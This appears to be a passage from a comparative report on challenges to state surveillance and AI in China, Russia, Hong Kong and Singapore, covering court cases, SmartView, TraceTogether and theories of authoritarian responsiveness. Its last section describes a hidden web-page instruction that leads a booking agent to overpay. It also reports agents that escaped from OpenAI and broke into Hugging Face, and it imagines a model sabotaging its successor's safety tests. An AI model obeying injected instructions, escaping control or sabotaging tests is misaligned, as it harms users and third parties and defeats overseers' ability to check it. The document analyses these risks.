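Nobody in mainland China can challenge a surveillance system in a court outside the party-state or vote out the leaders who ordered it. Russia, Hong Kong and Singapore each differ from the mainland in one of these respects. Until 2022 Russians could take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. Hong Kong has a privacy commissioner and common-law courts that can overrule the police. Singapore holds contested elections. With a case or two from each place, the comparison can only suggest which difference matters.

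### How democracy indices classify them

Freedom House scores places out of 100, with up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden uses ratings from thousands of country experts and sorts states into categories from closed autocracy to liberal democracy.

Russia's classification as non-democratic is the least disputed of the three. V-Dem calls it an electoral autocracy, according to IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*, and Freedom House has long rated it "not free".

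Freedom House rates Hong Kong "partly free", with 41 points to mainland China's 9, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. The label fairly describes daily life in Hong Kong but is misleading about its government. Freedom House's *Hong Kong* (2026) gives the territory 32 of 60 points for civil liberties but only 9 of 40 for political rights, including none of the 12 points for elections. Voters directly choose 20 of the 90 legislators, all from candidates vetted by a government-appointed committee.

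Singapore's classification as an autocracy is more disputed. UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), based on V-Dem's figures, lists it as an autocracy alongside China, India and Indonesia, though voters in India and Indonesia have replaced governments. Singapore ranks near the middle of 179 countries on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy. In a commentary in the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), four of the project's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between categories arbitrary and warn that countries in different categories may be quite similar.

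### Alena Popova's lawsuits in Moscow

Alena Popova, a Russian women's rights activist, protested alone outside parliament in 2018 against sexual harassment. A court fined her 20,000 roubles after watching surveillance footage that showed her face magnified 32 times, according to Belsat's *Russian court refuses to ban facial recognition system in Moscow*. She concluded that the city had analysed her face without permission. In October 2019 she sued, arguing that Russian law requires written consent for biometric data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

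The defendants were the Moscow police, the city's information technology department and the local office of the data regulator. They argued that the cameras were used to look for snow near apartment buildings as well as to identify people, according to Interfax's *Court declines suit against Moscow authorities contesting legality of facial recognition system*. They also said Popova had no proof that facial recognition had identified her, because police had identified her on the spot, DW reported. Human Rights Watch also says police detained her on the spot, so the city probably had the stronger case on that point. The judge rejected the suit on 6 November 2019.

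In her second suit, Popova asked for a ban on the technology at protests and other mass events. A court rejected it in March 2020 on the same grounds, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian court rules in favor of facial recognition over privacy claims* (2020). Moscow had fitted more than 105,000 cameras with the software by then, and used them during the case to catch people breaking coronavirus quarantine. Popova's lawyer, Kirill Koroteev, said the ruling showed that people had no legal defence against facial recognition.

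Her consent argument was difficult from the start because Russia's data law lets the state process biometric data without consent for the administration of justice and under its laws on security, transport and police searches. These exceptions resemble the ones that shield the Chinese police.

### The man with the cardboard figure

Nikolay Glukhin got further than Popova because he could take his case abroad. On 23 August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Russians do not have to notify the authorities of a solo protest unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, identified him within two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after his protest. He said the officers told him the metro's face recognition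 cameras had found him.

A Moscow court decided that the figure counted as a quickly assembled object because it had a prop to hold it up. The court fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283), the maximum, and an appeal court upheld the fine. He then applied to the Strasbourg court, which ruled on 4 July 2023.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition on Glukhin, although no document recorded it. The police had identified him very quickly and offered no other explanation, and the government, when asked, cited the decree that introduced such cameras in the metro. The court also took into account that Russian law does not require police to record their use of the software, which left Glukhin with little chance of proving it. The same lack of evidence had counted against Popova in Moscow.

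The judges strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, because it allowed face searches in connection with any court case and set no limits on whom police could look for. The government could not point to any procedure for authorising searches. The judges held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that data about a protest deserves extra protection because it reveals a person's political opinions. Glukhin's offence was minor and endangered nobody, so using the technology to find him violated his right to private life, and convicting him violated his freedom of expression.

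The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs, in total about 57 times his fine. It declined to decide whether police may use facial recognition in general. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) notes that the court considered the technology highly intrusive but compatible with fundamental rights. A government could keep all its cameras and comply by writing detailed rules and limiting face searches to serious crimes.

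### After Russia's expulsion

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. The court could still hear Glukhin's case because the events took place before 16 September 2022, from which date Russia was no longer bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. But the Russian government had stopped answering the court's letters, and in June 2022 Russia adopted a law under which it does not carry out Strasbourg judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. Glukhin's became final in October 2023, so he has no realistic way to collect his award.

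People identified by Moscow's cameras can no longer take their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. They can still complain to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, but it cannot enforce its findings.

The ruling may do more good outside Russia than inside it. It was the first by an international court on facial recognition, and the Strasbourg judges will apply the same reasoning to the 46 remaining member states. Judges in other countries can also use that reasoning.

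All of Moscow's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition by September 2020, and the city had more than 220,000 cameras in 2022. The Strasbourg judgment quotes a 2022 report by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors arrests at protests. OVD-Info counted 219 cases in 2018 in which police detained people after a protest had ended, and found that the practice became widespread from 2020. Police took people from workplaces, university classes and, in one case, a school lesson. Police reports usually said only that an officer had "identified" the person.

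The authorities have since found new uses for the cameras. In April 2023 Moscow's military commissar said the city would use them to find men called up for military service. In March 2024, eight months after the Glukhin judgment, OVD-Info reported that police were using camera footage to trace people who had mourned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

### SmartView in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's police launched SmartView, a network of cameras in public places, in 2024. On 16 November 2026 they added facial recognition, along with software that monitors crowds and reads number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reports that the network has more than 10,000 cameras, with about 60,000 planned by 2028. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance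 faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), which carries an AFP report, reports only that police have installed more than 5,000. It is unclear why the figures differ.

The police say the software will help them find suspects and missing people, especially elderly people with dementia. An officer of at least inspector rank must approve a search, and the police keep the data for up to 180 days, according to *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter on surveillance. The force told the *Global Times* that officers review whatever the system flags before acting on it, and that the network also safeguards national security (Zhao 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). The police wrote these safeguards themselves and could presumably loosen them too.

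The police also want to connect cameras in shopping malls, perhaps the first by the end of 2026, and say this complies with Hong Kong's privacy law. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), by a volunteer group, found no public response from the privacy commissioner as of 8 November. That was three days after the police briefing, so the lack of a response may not mean much.

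Hong Kong's privacy ordinance gives a shopper stronger grounds for a challenge than mainland law does. It binds the government as well as companies, and the privacy commissioner can order either to stop a breach. But it exempts data used to detect crime where applying the normal rules would be likely to hinder the police. A shopper could argue that this exemption covers a request for footage of a particular robbery but not a permanent feed of everyone who walks past. The police would probably reply that a search for a wanted person only works if the cameras are already connected.

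Unlike judges in mainland China, Hong Kong's judges can limit police surveillance, and they have done so, although not in cases about AI. In 2006 the courts found that the rules on wiretapping violated the right to private communication in the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, and gave the government six months to replace them. The legislature then passed a law that requires a judge's approval for wiretaps. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that police may search an arrested person's phone without a warrant only if they cannot reasonably get one in time, and must keep a written record of the search.

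Neither ruling covers SmartView. The 2006 law deals with covert surveillance and largely excludes what people do in public places. A challenger would have to start from the general right to privacy, and would have good foreign cases to cite, including Glukhin's. In another, the English Court of Appeal found in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Hong Kong judges often consider English and Strasbourg decisions, though they don't have to follow them.

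The bigger obstacle to a legal challenge in Hong Kong is the political change since 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law. The law permits surveillance without a warrant, according to Freedom House. The police have said that SmartView protects national security, so they might be able to rely on these wider powers in court. There are also fewer possible challengers, because opposition parties and dozens of civil society groups have disbanded and 45 pro-democracy politicians and activists received prison sentences in 2024. Hong Kong has no freedom of information law, so a challenger would struggle to learn how the police choose whom to search for. The legislature passes most bills almost unanimously, so it is unlikely to press the police for an answer.

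### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020, and later handed out tokens that did the same job. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, but not where they were, and deleted the data after 25 days. Many people were wary at first. Several ministers promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, and the government tied the easing of pandemic restrictions to 70 percent of the population signing up. Sign-ups reportedly passed 70 percent on 21 December 2020, up from about 50 percent two weeks earlier.

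Two weeks later, on 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told parliament in answer to a question that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations, contrary to the earlier promise. Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to hand over data, and TraceTogether was not exempt. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, told parliament that he "had not thought of" the Code when he gave his assurance (Balakrishnan (2021), *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

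Some users said they would use the app less, according to RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021). In the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data (Mothership, 2021). About 5,900 users had left the scheme by April 2022 (Teo, *Data on number of requests to de-register from TraceTogether programme*, 2022), little more than one in a thousand. Total sign-ups kept rising, partly because people needed the app or token to enter places such as malls. Departure figures understate the anger, because people could stay registered and switch off Bluetooth.

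The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) lets police use contact-tracing data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The government introduced the bill on 1 February, and parliament debated it as urgent the next day. The limit on police use overrides every other law. People may refuse an order that breaches it, and an official who misuses the data faces up to two years in prison. Only parliament can change the list of crimes. Once a minister decides that a contact-tracing system is no longer needed, the government must delete its data. China's rules on health code data were looser.

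Opposition politicians wanted tighter limits on police access to TraceTogether data. Singh (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, said he would prefer that the police have no access at all, but his Workers' Party supported the bill because it cut back the much wider power in section 20. Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, asked who would decide whether a crime fell within the seven categories, since the investigator should not be the only judge. In reply, Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, promised that an inspector or more senior officer would have to make the request and that the criminal investigation department would have to approve it. Both checks are internal to the police, and the bill did not include Singh's proposal for an independent commissioner.

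The police asked for TraceTogether data once, in a murder case from May 2020, and do not seem to have used the data again (Shanmugam, 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). The government shut the system down in early 2024 and deleted everything except the data from that case (digital ministry MDDI, 2024, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*). The exception is a little odd, because Tan had told parliament that the suspect did not have the app, so police obtained no useful data. Perhaps the government kept data from a witness.

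### Why Singapore could limit its police

The limit took little away from the police, who had made one request and got nothing useful from it. It helped the health authorities, because TraceTogether worked only if people carried it with Bluetooth switched on. When the government introduced the bill, it said it still needed people's "strong support and active usage" (MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021)). Ministers knew that Singapore's residents could weaken the system by not using it, without protesting or going to court. Moscow's commuters cannot weaken a camera system in this way.

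A lawsuit would probably have failed, because the police had a clear legal power and a minister's assurance in a speech does not normally override a statute. Singapore's general privacy law would not have helped either, since it exempts public agencies.

Parliament's part is harder to judge. Opposition parties had won a record ten elected seats in July 2020, and their members questioned ministers about the broken promise. But the truth had come out in answer to a question from Christopher de Souza, a member of the ruling party, which held 83 of the 93 elected seats and did not have to face voters again until 2025. Other members asked the government to let police use the data for more crimes, and Tan refused. Contested elections gave critics a public place to speak and made ministers answer them, but they probably did not force the government to act.

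### Foreign courts, local judges or elections

| Outcome | Mainland China | Russia | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy for one person | Deletion and another way in, from companies | A Strasbourg award that Russia will not pay | Possible through the courts or the privacy commissioner | Deletion on request |
| Changed practice for all users | Fewer fines for delivery riders | None | Too early to tell | Deletion of nearly all the data in 2024 |
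| General rule for a sector | 2021 judicial interpretation on face recognition | None in Russia; a precedent for the rest of Europe | Too early to tell | 2021 law on contact-tracing systems |
| Limit on a state agency's own use | End of phone searches by traffic police in two regions | None | Court rulings on wiretaps and phone searches; for SmartView, the police's own rules | Police access only for seven categories of crime |
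| Withdrawal of a system | Some local scoring schemes; most health code checks | None | None; the network is growing | TraceTogether, once the government thought the pandemic had eased |

Of the courts compared here, the European Court of Human Rights reasoned most carefully about facial recognition, but its judgment changed practice the least. The court depended on Russia to carry out the judgment, and Russia was no longer a member of the Council of Europe. Even a member state can be slow to change its laws after losing in Strasbourg, but it usually pays the compensation awarded, and its own judges can apply the ruling in later cases.

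Local judges seem to matter more than contested elections, though the evidence is thin. Hong Kong's courts restricted tools that the police valued and that worked without anyone's cooperation, while Singapore's parliament restricted a tool the police barely used. If elections had been the main cause in Singapore, one would expect similar limits on the police's cameras, yet Singh complained in the same debate that the government was buying new generations of them with little public discussion.

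The 2006 ruling in Hong Kong does not isolate the effect of judges, because voters directly elected half of the legislature that wrote the new wiretapping law. A court challenge to SmartView would be a better test, because the opposition has since gone from the legislature. The courts can still review the police, although Beijing can override them by reinterpreting the Basic Law. If a judge ordered the police to adopt stricter rules for face searches and the government complied, that would be good evidence that independent courts can restrain state AI without competitive elections.

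## Why rulers allow some challenges and stop others

In 2022 a court in Tianjin made a property manager delete Gu's face data, while a court in Shandong refused to make a pharmacy delete a customer's personal information. Both plaintiffs made similar demands of private businesses, but the state had a use for the pharmacy's records. Scholars offer three main explanations for why leaders who face no competitive elections give way in some disputes but not others: they want public support, they want to know what local officials are doing, or they fear unrest.

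### Public support

Jia argues that China's leaders passed privacy laws to keep people's support for a state that watches them closely. The argument has four steps.

1. Rulers need people to believe that they have a right to rule, because ruling by force alone costs too much in the long run. Leaders who cannot point to an election can earn this belief by solving people's problems and by governing through law.
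2. China moved daily life online faster than almost any other country, which exposed people to fraud, leaks and intrusive companies. Many became angry.
3. The leadership can turn this anger into support by passing privacy laws and punishing those who break them, as long as the culprits are criminals, companies or careless local governments.
4. People who see the central government as the guardian of their privacy will judge its own surveillance more kindly.

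There is good evidence that people were angry and that the leadership noticed. In 2016 Xu Yuyu, an 18-year-old from Shandong who was about to start university, lost her tuition money to a caller who knew her personal details, and died of a heart attack when she discovered the fraud. Courts, prosecutors and police responded with new guidance on stolen data and phone fraud. In 2018 Robin Li, a founder of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were more willing than others to trade privacy for convenience. The state broadcaster retorted that users had no choice, and welcomed proposals for stricter rules. Xi Jinping, the Party leader, mentioned personal information only once in his 2022 report to the Party Congress, alongside food and drug safety rather than in the passages on digital trade.

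The last step has less support. Jia relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. Someone who keeps hearing that the state protects privacy, and who also sees police cameras on every corner, may eventually decide that the cameras are protection too. In a 2019 four-country survey by Kostka and her co-authors, 60 percent of Chinese respondents trusted the central government's use of face recognition, but only 17 percent accepted its use by private companies. Among Americans, the figures were 35 and 30 percent. This pattern fits Jia's argument, but the survey came two years before the PIPL, so the law cannot have produced it.

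If Jia is right, we should expect officials to publicly side with people who complain about companies and local governments, to do so in the name of the law, and never to let the blame reach the central government.

### Information about local officials

In *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics*, Ginsburg and Moustafa give five reasons why rulers may want courts with some real independence: to control opponents, look legitimate, keep officials in line, reassure investors, and shift blame for unpopular reforms to the courts. Moustafa (2014) writes that until recently scholars generally regarded courts under authoritarian rule as little more than for show.

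Of the reasons rulers allow challenges, keeping officials in line matters most in disputes over surveillance. Leaders depend on subordinates who know more than they do and have little reason to share what they know. Censorship makes this worse by silencing the journalists and pressure groups who would otherwise expose misconduct. A citizen who sues an official supplies the missing information. During Mexico's seven decades of single-party rule, for example, people could challenge in court how an individual bureaucrat had applied a policy without threatening the policy itself. Such lawsuits help leaders control officials only if judges sometimes rule against the state.

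Independent judges can also cause trouble for rulers, who limit what they do. Ginsburg and Moustafa describe regimes that send political cases to special courts, restrict who can sue, or weaken the lawyers and groups who help plaintiffs. Judges often restrain themselves. Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court issued dozens of rulings that expanded basic rights, but never ruled on the emergency laws or on the transfer of civilians to military courts. Chinese judges show similar restraint when they protect residents from property managers but decline to question pandemic data collection.

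Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, applies the same reasoning to the press. In his mathematical model, a government decides how much investigative reporting on low-level officials to allow. This reporting improves local government, but it can also reveal that discontent is widespread, which might encourage people to rise up together. The government therefore adjusts how much it allows to the level of social tension. If the internet spreads more information that the government cannot control, the government may give journalists less freedom. The model shows that such a policy would make sense for a ruler, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders follow it.

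If this explanation is right, the leadership should be most tolerant of complaints about local officials, and less tolerant in tense times. It needs complaints about companies less, because its own inspectors can check those companies.

### Fear of unrest

Protests can damage an official's career, disrupt the office's work and spread to other places. Officials who want to avoid them have the most reason to pay attention to complaints that could unite people.

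Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested this on 2,103 Chinese county governments. They posted a request for help on each county's official web forum from an invented man. He and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son was at school, and his residential committee had told him that he did not qualify for the national minimum income benefit. About a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. The rest received it with either a threat of joint action with neighbours, a threat to report the problem to higher officials, or a claim of long-standing loyalty to the Party. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

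| What the man added | Counties that replied | Counties that replied where anyone could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% |
| He and others in his position would see what they could do together | 42% | 32% |
| He would have to report the problem to higher officials | 40% | 26% |
| He was a long-standing, loyal Party member | 36% | 25% |

Hinting at joint action and threatening to report officials to their superiors both raised the reply rate by more than chance would explain, and expressing loyalty did not. The hint of joint action was very mild, and some people who read it in advance doubted it would have any effect, but it also clearly increased the number of public replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply is the easiest way to reassure a whole group, while an official who fears a report to superiors would rather settle the matter quietly.

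The experiment supports the information explanation about as well as the unrest explanation. The two threats had statistically indistinguishable effects, and county officials may fear a protest mainly because their superiors would hear of it. The experiment also measured only written replies to one kind of request, so it does not show whether anyone would have received the benefit. Even with the most effective threat, 58 percent of counties did not reply.

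*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on appeals to regulators about companies that broke pollution rules. Public appeals on social media cut violations and emissions substantially, while private appeals had a modest effect. According to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, extra likes and shares made regulators 40 percent more likely to reply in writing and 65 percent more likely to inspect the site. Neither experiment involved AI, but a polluting factory resembles a shop that scans faces unlawfully, since in both cases a company is breaking an existing rule.

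If rulers act mainly out of fear of unrest, their response should depend on how easily a grievance could spread, whoever caused it. They may make concessions, but they can also stop a protest by arresting its organisers.

### Growth, security and foreign influence

Other accounts of Chinese privacy law leave out public anger. On these accounts, the leadership wants shoppers to trust online business, wants other countries to let their data flow to China, or wants to keep sensitive data away from hostile actors. Jia accepts that each motive played a part but thinks that together they still leave too much unexplained.

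The most common explanation is that rulers allow privacy challenges because consumer trust helps the economy grow. Jia replies that China's share of the world's e-commerce rose from under 1 percent to over 40 percent in about a decade, and that its online market overtook America's in 2013, before most of its privacy rules existed. Weak protection evidently did not keep shoppers away. But leaders could still have worried by 2021 that trust was declining, so this does not rule out the growth explanation. A stronger objection is that some challenges, such as those over whether traffic police may search a driver's phone, have nothing to do with growth.

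Foreign influence gives China a reason to copy other countries' laws. By the start of 2021, 145 countries had data privacy laws, most of them influenced by the European Union's, and dozens of laws allowed data to be sent abroad only to places that protect it adequately. But Chinese officials began drafting privacy legislation in the early 2000s, before the leadership treated data as a strategic asset. Diplomacy also cannot explain domestic campaigns against data thieves.

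Security concerns clearly shaped parts of the PIPL, which makes some operators store data in China and lets the CAC blacklist foreign organisations. Yet the police's model cases include people who stole the personal details of the elderly to sell them fraudulent health products, a crime that poses little threat to the state. Didi, a ride-hailing company, is a more mixed case. The CAC investigated it over cybersecurity and fined it $1.2 billion in 2022, mostly for privacy violations such as unlawfully collecting 107 million pieces of passengers' face data. The CAC relied partly on the PIPL, although the law did not technically apply to conduct from before it took effect. Jia concludes that the CAC overstated its privacy concerns but did not invent them.

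Rulers' interests in growth and security seem to explain the gaps in the rules better than the rules themselves do. A government that wants growth has reason to exempt algorithm training from the 2025 Measures and to give AI developers a "margin for error" in court, while one that worries about security has reason to let the police film people without asking them.

### Is it only a performance?

Sceptics doubt that official responses protect people much. Jia cites the legal scholar Alex Wang's writing on Chinese environmental policy and Iza Ding's book on the same subject, *The Performative State*. Wang argues that leaders gain support simply by passing a reform, because it shows that they care, and that short enforcement campaigns can look like action even if they change little.

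This is close to Jia's view, since people's support depends on what they think the state has done, and censorship makes that hard to check. The disagreement is about how much changes in practice. Wuxi's ceremony to destroy pandemic data was partly for show, since the city could have deleted the records without one. Some parks still insisted on face scans in 2026, which also suggests that officials cared more about issuing rules than enforcing them. But Meituan did stop fining its riders for lateness, and Buntaine and colleagues found that pollution fell, with no offsetting rise at other firms. Officials seem to enforce rules incompletely and to do most about problems the public can see.

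### Testing the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, it helps to know who the target of each dispute was, whether the grievance could spread, and whether a central policy was at stake.

| Dispute | Target | Could it spread? | Central policy at stake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-scan gates in Tianjin and Chongqing | Property companies | Among neighbours | No | Remedies for two residents |
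| Delivery deadlines | Platforms | Across the country | No | Fewer fines after five years; one organiser detained |
| Red codes in Zhengzhou | City officials | Across the country | Yes, but critics were defending it | Officials punished |
| Suzhou's civility code | A city government | Across the city | No | Trial ended after three days |
| Phone searches by traffic police | Two regional governments | Among drivers | No | Rules removed |
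| Shanghai police data leak | City police | Up to a billion people | Probably, since police gather such data everywhere | Censorship |
| Online identity scheme | Two central bodies | Among all internet users | Yes | Adopted as voluntary; critical post removed |
| Zero-Covid controls | The central leadership | Across the country | Yes | Dropped; some protesters detained |
| Profiling of Uyghurs | Central and regional authorities | Authorities prevented it | Yes | No change by any domestic channel |

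Rulers' desire for public support best explains why companies are so often blamed and why courts and ministries publicise their cases against them. It also fits what happened to Lao Dongyan, who won a choice of ways to enter her housing compound in 2020 but was censored when she criticised the state's pandemic controls. Jia cites a news report that she disappeared from Chinese social media shortly before the 2022 Party Congress.

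The information explanation best fits Zhengzhou and the phone searches, where local officials had misused their powers and the centre corrected them. It fits the courts less well. If the leadership used lawsuits to learn how officials handle personal data, Jia's search of court records should have found more than one administrative case among 165. The Party appears to rely instead on journalists, prosecutors and its own discipline system.

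Fear of unrest explains why officials act quickly, but not whether they will repress or concede. The bank depositors' street protest in Zhengzhou led to both beatings and a promise of repayment. Fear of unrest also does not explain why Gu and Li won, since each sued alone and gave no sign of organising anyone.

Some events fit none of the three. After the Shanghai leak, the centre could have punished a few city officials and presented itself as the public's protector, as it did in Zhengzhou, but censors suppressed the subject. Embarrassment over a police database may have outweighed the chance to win support. The 2026 law on public interest litigation is also puzzling, because it left personal information off the list of subjects on which prosecutors can sue agencies. Such suits gave the leadership both information about local governments and a chance to look protective. Guo Bing's case against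 the safari park does not fit either. He sued a company, his cause was popular and the case threatened no central policy, yet the judges avoided the main question, probably because contract law let them decide the case without it.

### When a challenge tends to succeed

Nearly every successful challenge in China targeted a company or a lower level of government, and the leadership could grant the remedy without giving up a policy of its own. *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) finds that Chinese censors draw a similar line, treating attacks on the Party's rule more harshly than complaints about the government's performance. The main exception is the end of zero-Covid, which followed protests in several cities and came when the policy was already failing.

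Other conditions affect how much a challenger wins, and how fast:

- People can see the harm and prove it. Depositors could show that their codes turned red, but someone whom the police found through a face search rarely knows about it.
- Many people share the grievance, but nobody organises them. The county experiment shows that officials respond to a hint of joint action, and the arrest of Chen Guojiang, who ran the riders' chat groups, shows the risk of going further.
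- Giving way is cheap. Suzhou lost a trial with a few thousand users, while the delivery platforms, which had money at stake, took years to change.
- The system needs people's cooperation. Singapore's ministers limited police access to TraceTogether data while they still needed residents to carry the app. A street camera works whether or not people approve of it.

What a challenger needs also depends on the outcome they seek. One resident can win a personal remedy without publicity. Changing a practice for all users or securing a general rule for a sector has usually taken a scandal, a regulator ready to act, or both. Limiting a state agency's own use of AI has required a higher body willing to overrule the agency. The systems withdrawn have mostly been local ones that were new or still being planned.

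These conditions come from the same cases they explain, and most of those cases are known because they attracted attention. A fairer test would use future cases, and the online identity scheme could provide one because its rules describe the network number as voluntary. If a single city required the number on its buses, complaints should succeed, since the city would be breaking a central rule. If the police ministry and the CAC required it everywhere, complaints should achieve little unless they turned into protests in many cities at once.

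## Whether these checks would work on more capable AI

Most successful challenges in China concerned software that does one fairly simple job, such as matching a face or setting a rider's deadline. More capable AI can work through a long task by itself, and a company or ministry may keep its best model for its own staff. Both changes make it harder for outsiders to find out what went wrong and whom to blame.

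### Five steps from harm to remedy

A legal challenge has to meet five conditions to succeed. Someone has to notice the harm, and there has to be an identifiable victim. The victim, or someone acting for them, has to show what caused the harm and find a defendant the law lets them sue. The remedy then has to come before the damage is permanent. Li's dispute over the gate in Chongqing met all five conditions. The camera was in plain view, the property company did not deny using it, and deleting the data remedied the harm.

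| Step | An AI agent on general sale | A model used only inside a company or ministry | AI for policing or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Likely, if the loss is large | Staff may notice; outsiders rarely will | Likely for a deleted post, unlikely for a search |
| Naming a victim | Easy | Often impossible before an accident | Easy, but the victim may not know |
| Showing the cause | Possible with the company's records | Very hard without an insider | Very hard |
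| Finding someone to sue | Easy, unless the developer is abroad or gave the model away | Possible for a company; for a ministry, only over a particular decision | Rarely possible |
| Getting a remedy in time | Likely for lost money, unlikely for leaked data | Unlikely if the accident spreads | Unlikely |

### An agent that anyone can buy

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task for a user on its own, such as comparing hotels, paying for a room and filing the receipt. Suppose that Hu, who sued Ctrip over her hotel bill, had left the booking to an agent, and the agent paid double because the hotel's web page contained a hidden instruction to accept a higher price. Hu would see the bill, but she would have to work out whether to blame the hotel, the company that sold her the agent, the developer of the model behind it, or herself. Only the company that sold her the agent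 would have a record of what the agent had read.

In May 2026, the CAC and other Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Keeping a person in charge is sensible, but if Hu tapped "approve", the company can argue in court that the decision was hers. Under the fault rule in the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinions, it could add that it had taken the usual precautions.

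Agents can also harm people who never chose to use one. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. A company with many AI engineers could trace an attack like this, but a shopkeeper in Changsha whose records disappeared overnight probably could not find out what had happened.

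GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it, modify it and run it on their own computers. If a stranger used such a model to attack the shopkeeper, there might be no company to complain to. The stranger would be liable but hard to find, and under the 2026 opinions, judges can excuse developers who release free open-source code and disclose its risks.

### A model that never leaves the building

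AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". If a model in such a project sabotaged its successor's safety tests, no customer would see it.

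Before an accident, it would also be unclear who could sue. Under China's Civil Code, people can ask a court to remove a danger that an unlawful act poses to their safety, but they would have to show that the model threatened them, and only the company holds the records they would need. Environmental law, by contrast, lets registered groups sue over a serious risk of pollution before the damage occurs. A similar rule for dangerous AI would let groups sue before anyone is harmed.

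Regulators could inspect the company without a complaint, but some of their main rules do not cover internal models. The 2023 measures on generative AI exclude organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public in mainland China, and the 2025 measures on facial recognition exempt algorithm training. General laws on cybersecurity and data still apply.

A ministry's internal model would affect people outside the ministry, though they might not know it. If a model advised officials on who should get a welfare benefit, an applicant rejected on its advice would receive an ordinary refusal. The applicant could sue, and the ministry would have to prove that the refusal was lawful. But the judge could overturn the refusal without learning that the model's advice had led officials to wrongly reject a thousand other people, so the model would stay in use.

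### Police and censors

The police platform in Xinjiang flagged people for fairly crude reasons, such as using too much electricity. A more capable system could flag someone based on a combination of their messages, purchases and movements, and the officer reading the result could not explain it. This would make a lawsuit harder even for a victim who knew about the search, because a judge can check whether a stated reason is lawful but would have little to review if the police had only a score. The law on criminal procedure and state secrets would usually keep the case out of open court anyway.

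Users can see when a platform has deleted a post, but not always when it has shown the post to fewer people. A court made one platform explain why it had labelled a user's text as AI-generated, but a court is unlikely to question a platform's explanation that the government told it to delete a post.

Better censorship would also weaken challenges to every other kind of AI. Part of the criticism on Chinese social media survives because companies do not want to annoy their users by deleting more than their rivals do. Software that could remove only the few posts officials objected to would annoy fewer people, so companies would have less reason to resist censorship. Officials could then hide a laboratory accident, for example, more thoroughly than when censors relied on keywords and tired staff.

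### What police AI does to protest

Delivery riders and bank depositors got results partly because officials worry about crowds. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces that worry. They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports. They searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies.

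The researchers first asked whether unrest leads police to buy AI. They compared each prefecture (a unit between a county and a province) with itself over time, allowing for nationwide changes in each quarter. When unrest rose by about 18 events in a quarter (one standard deviation), police purchases rose by roughly 0.7 of a contract in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), against an average of 1.7.

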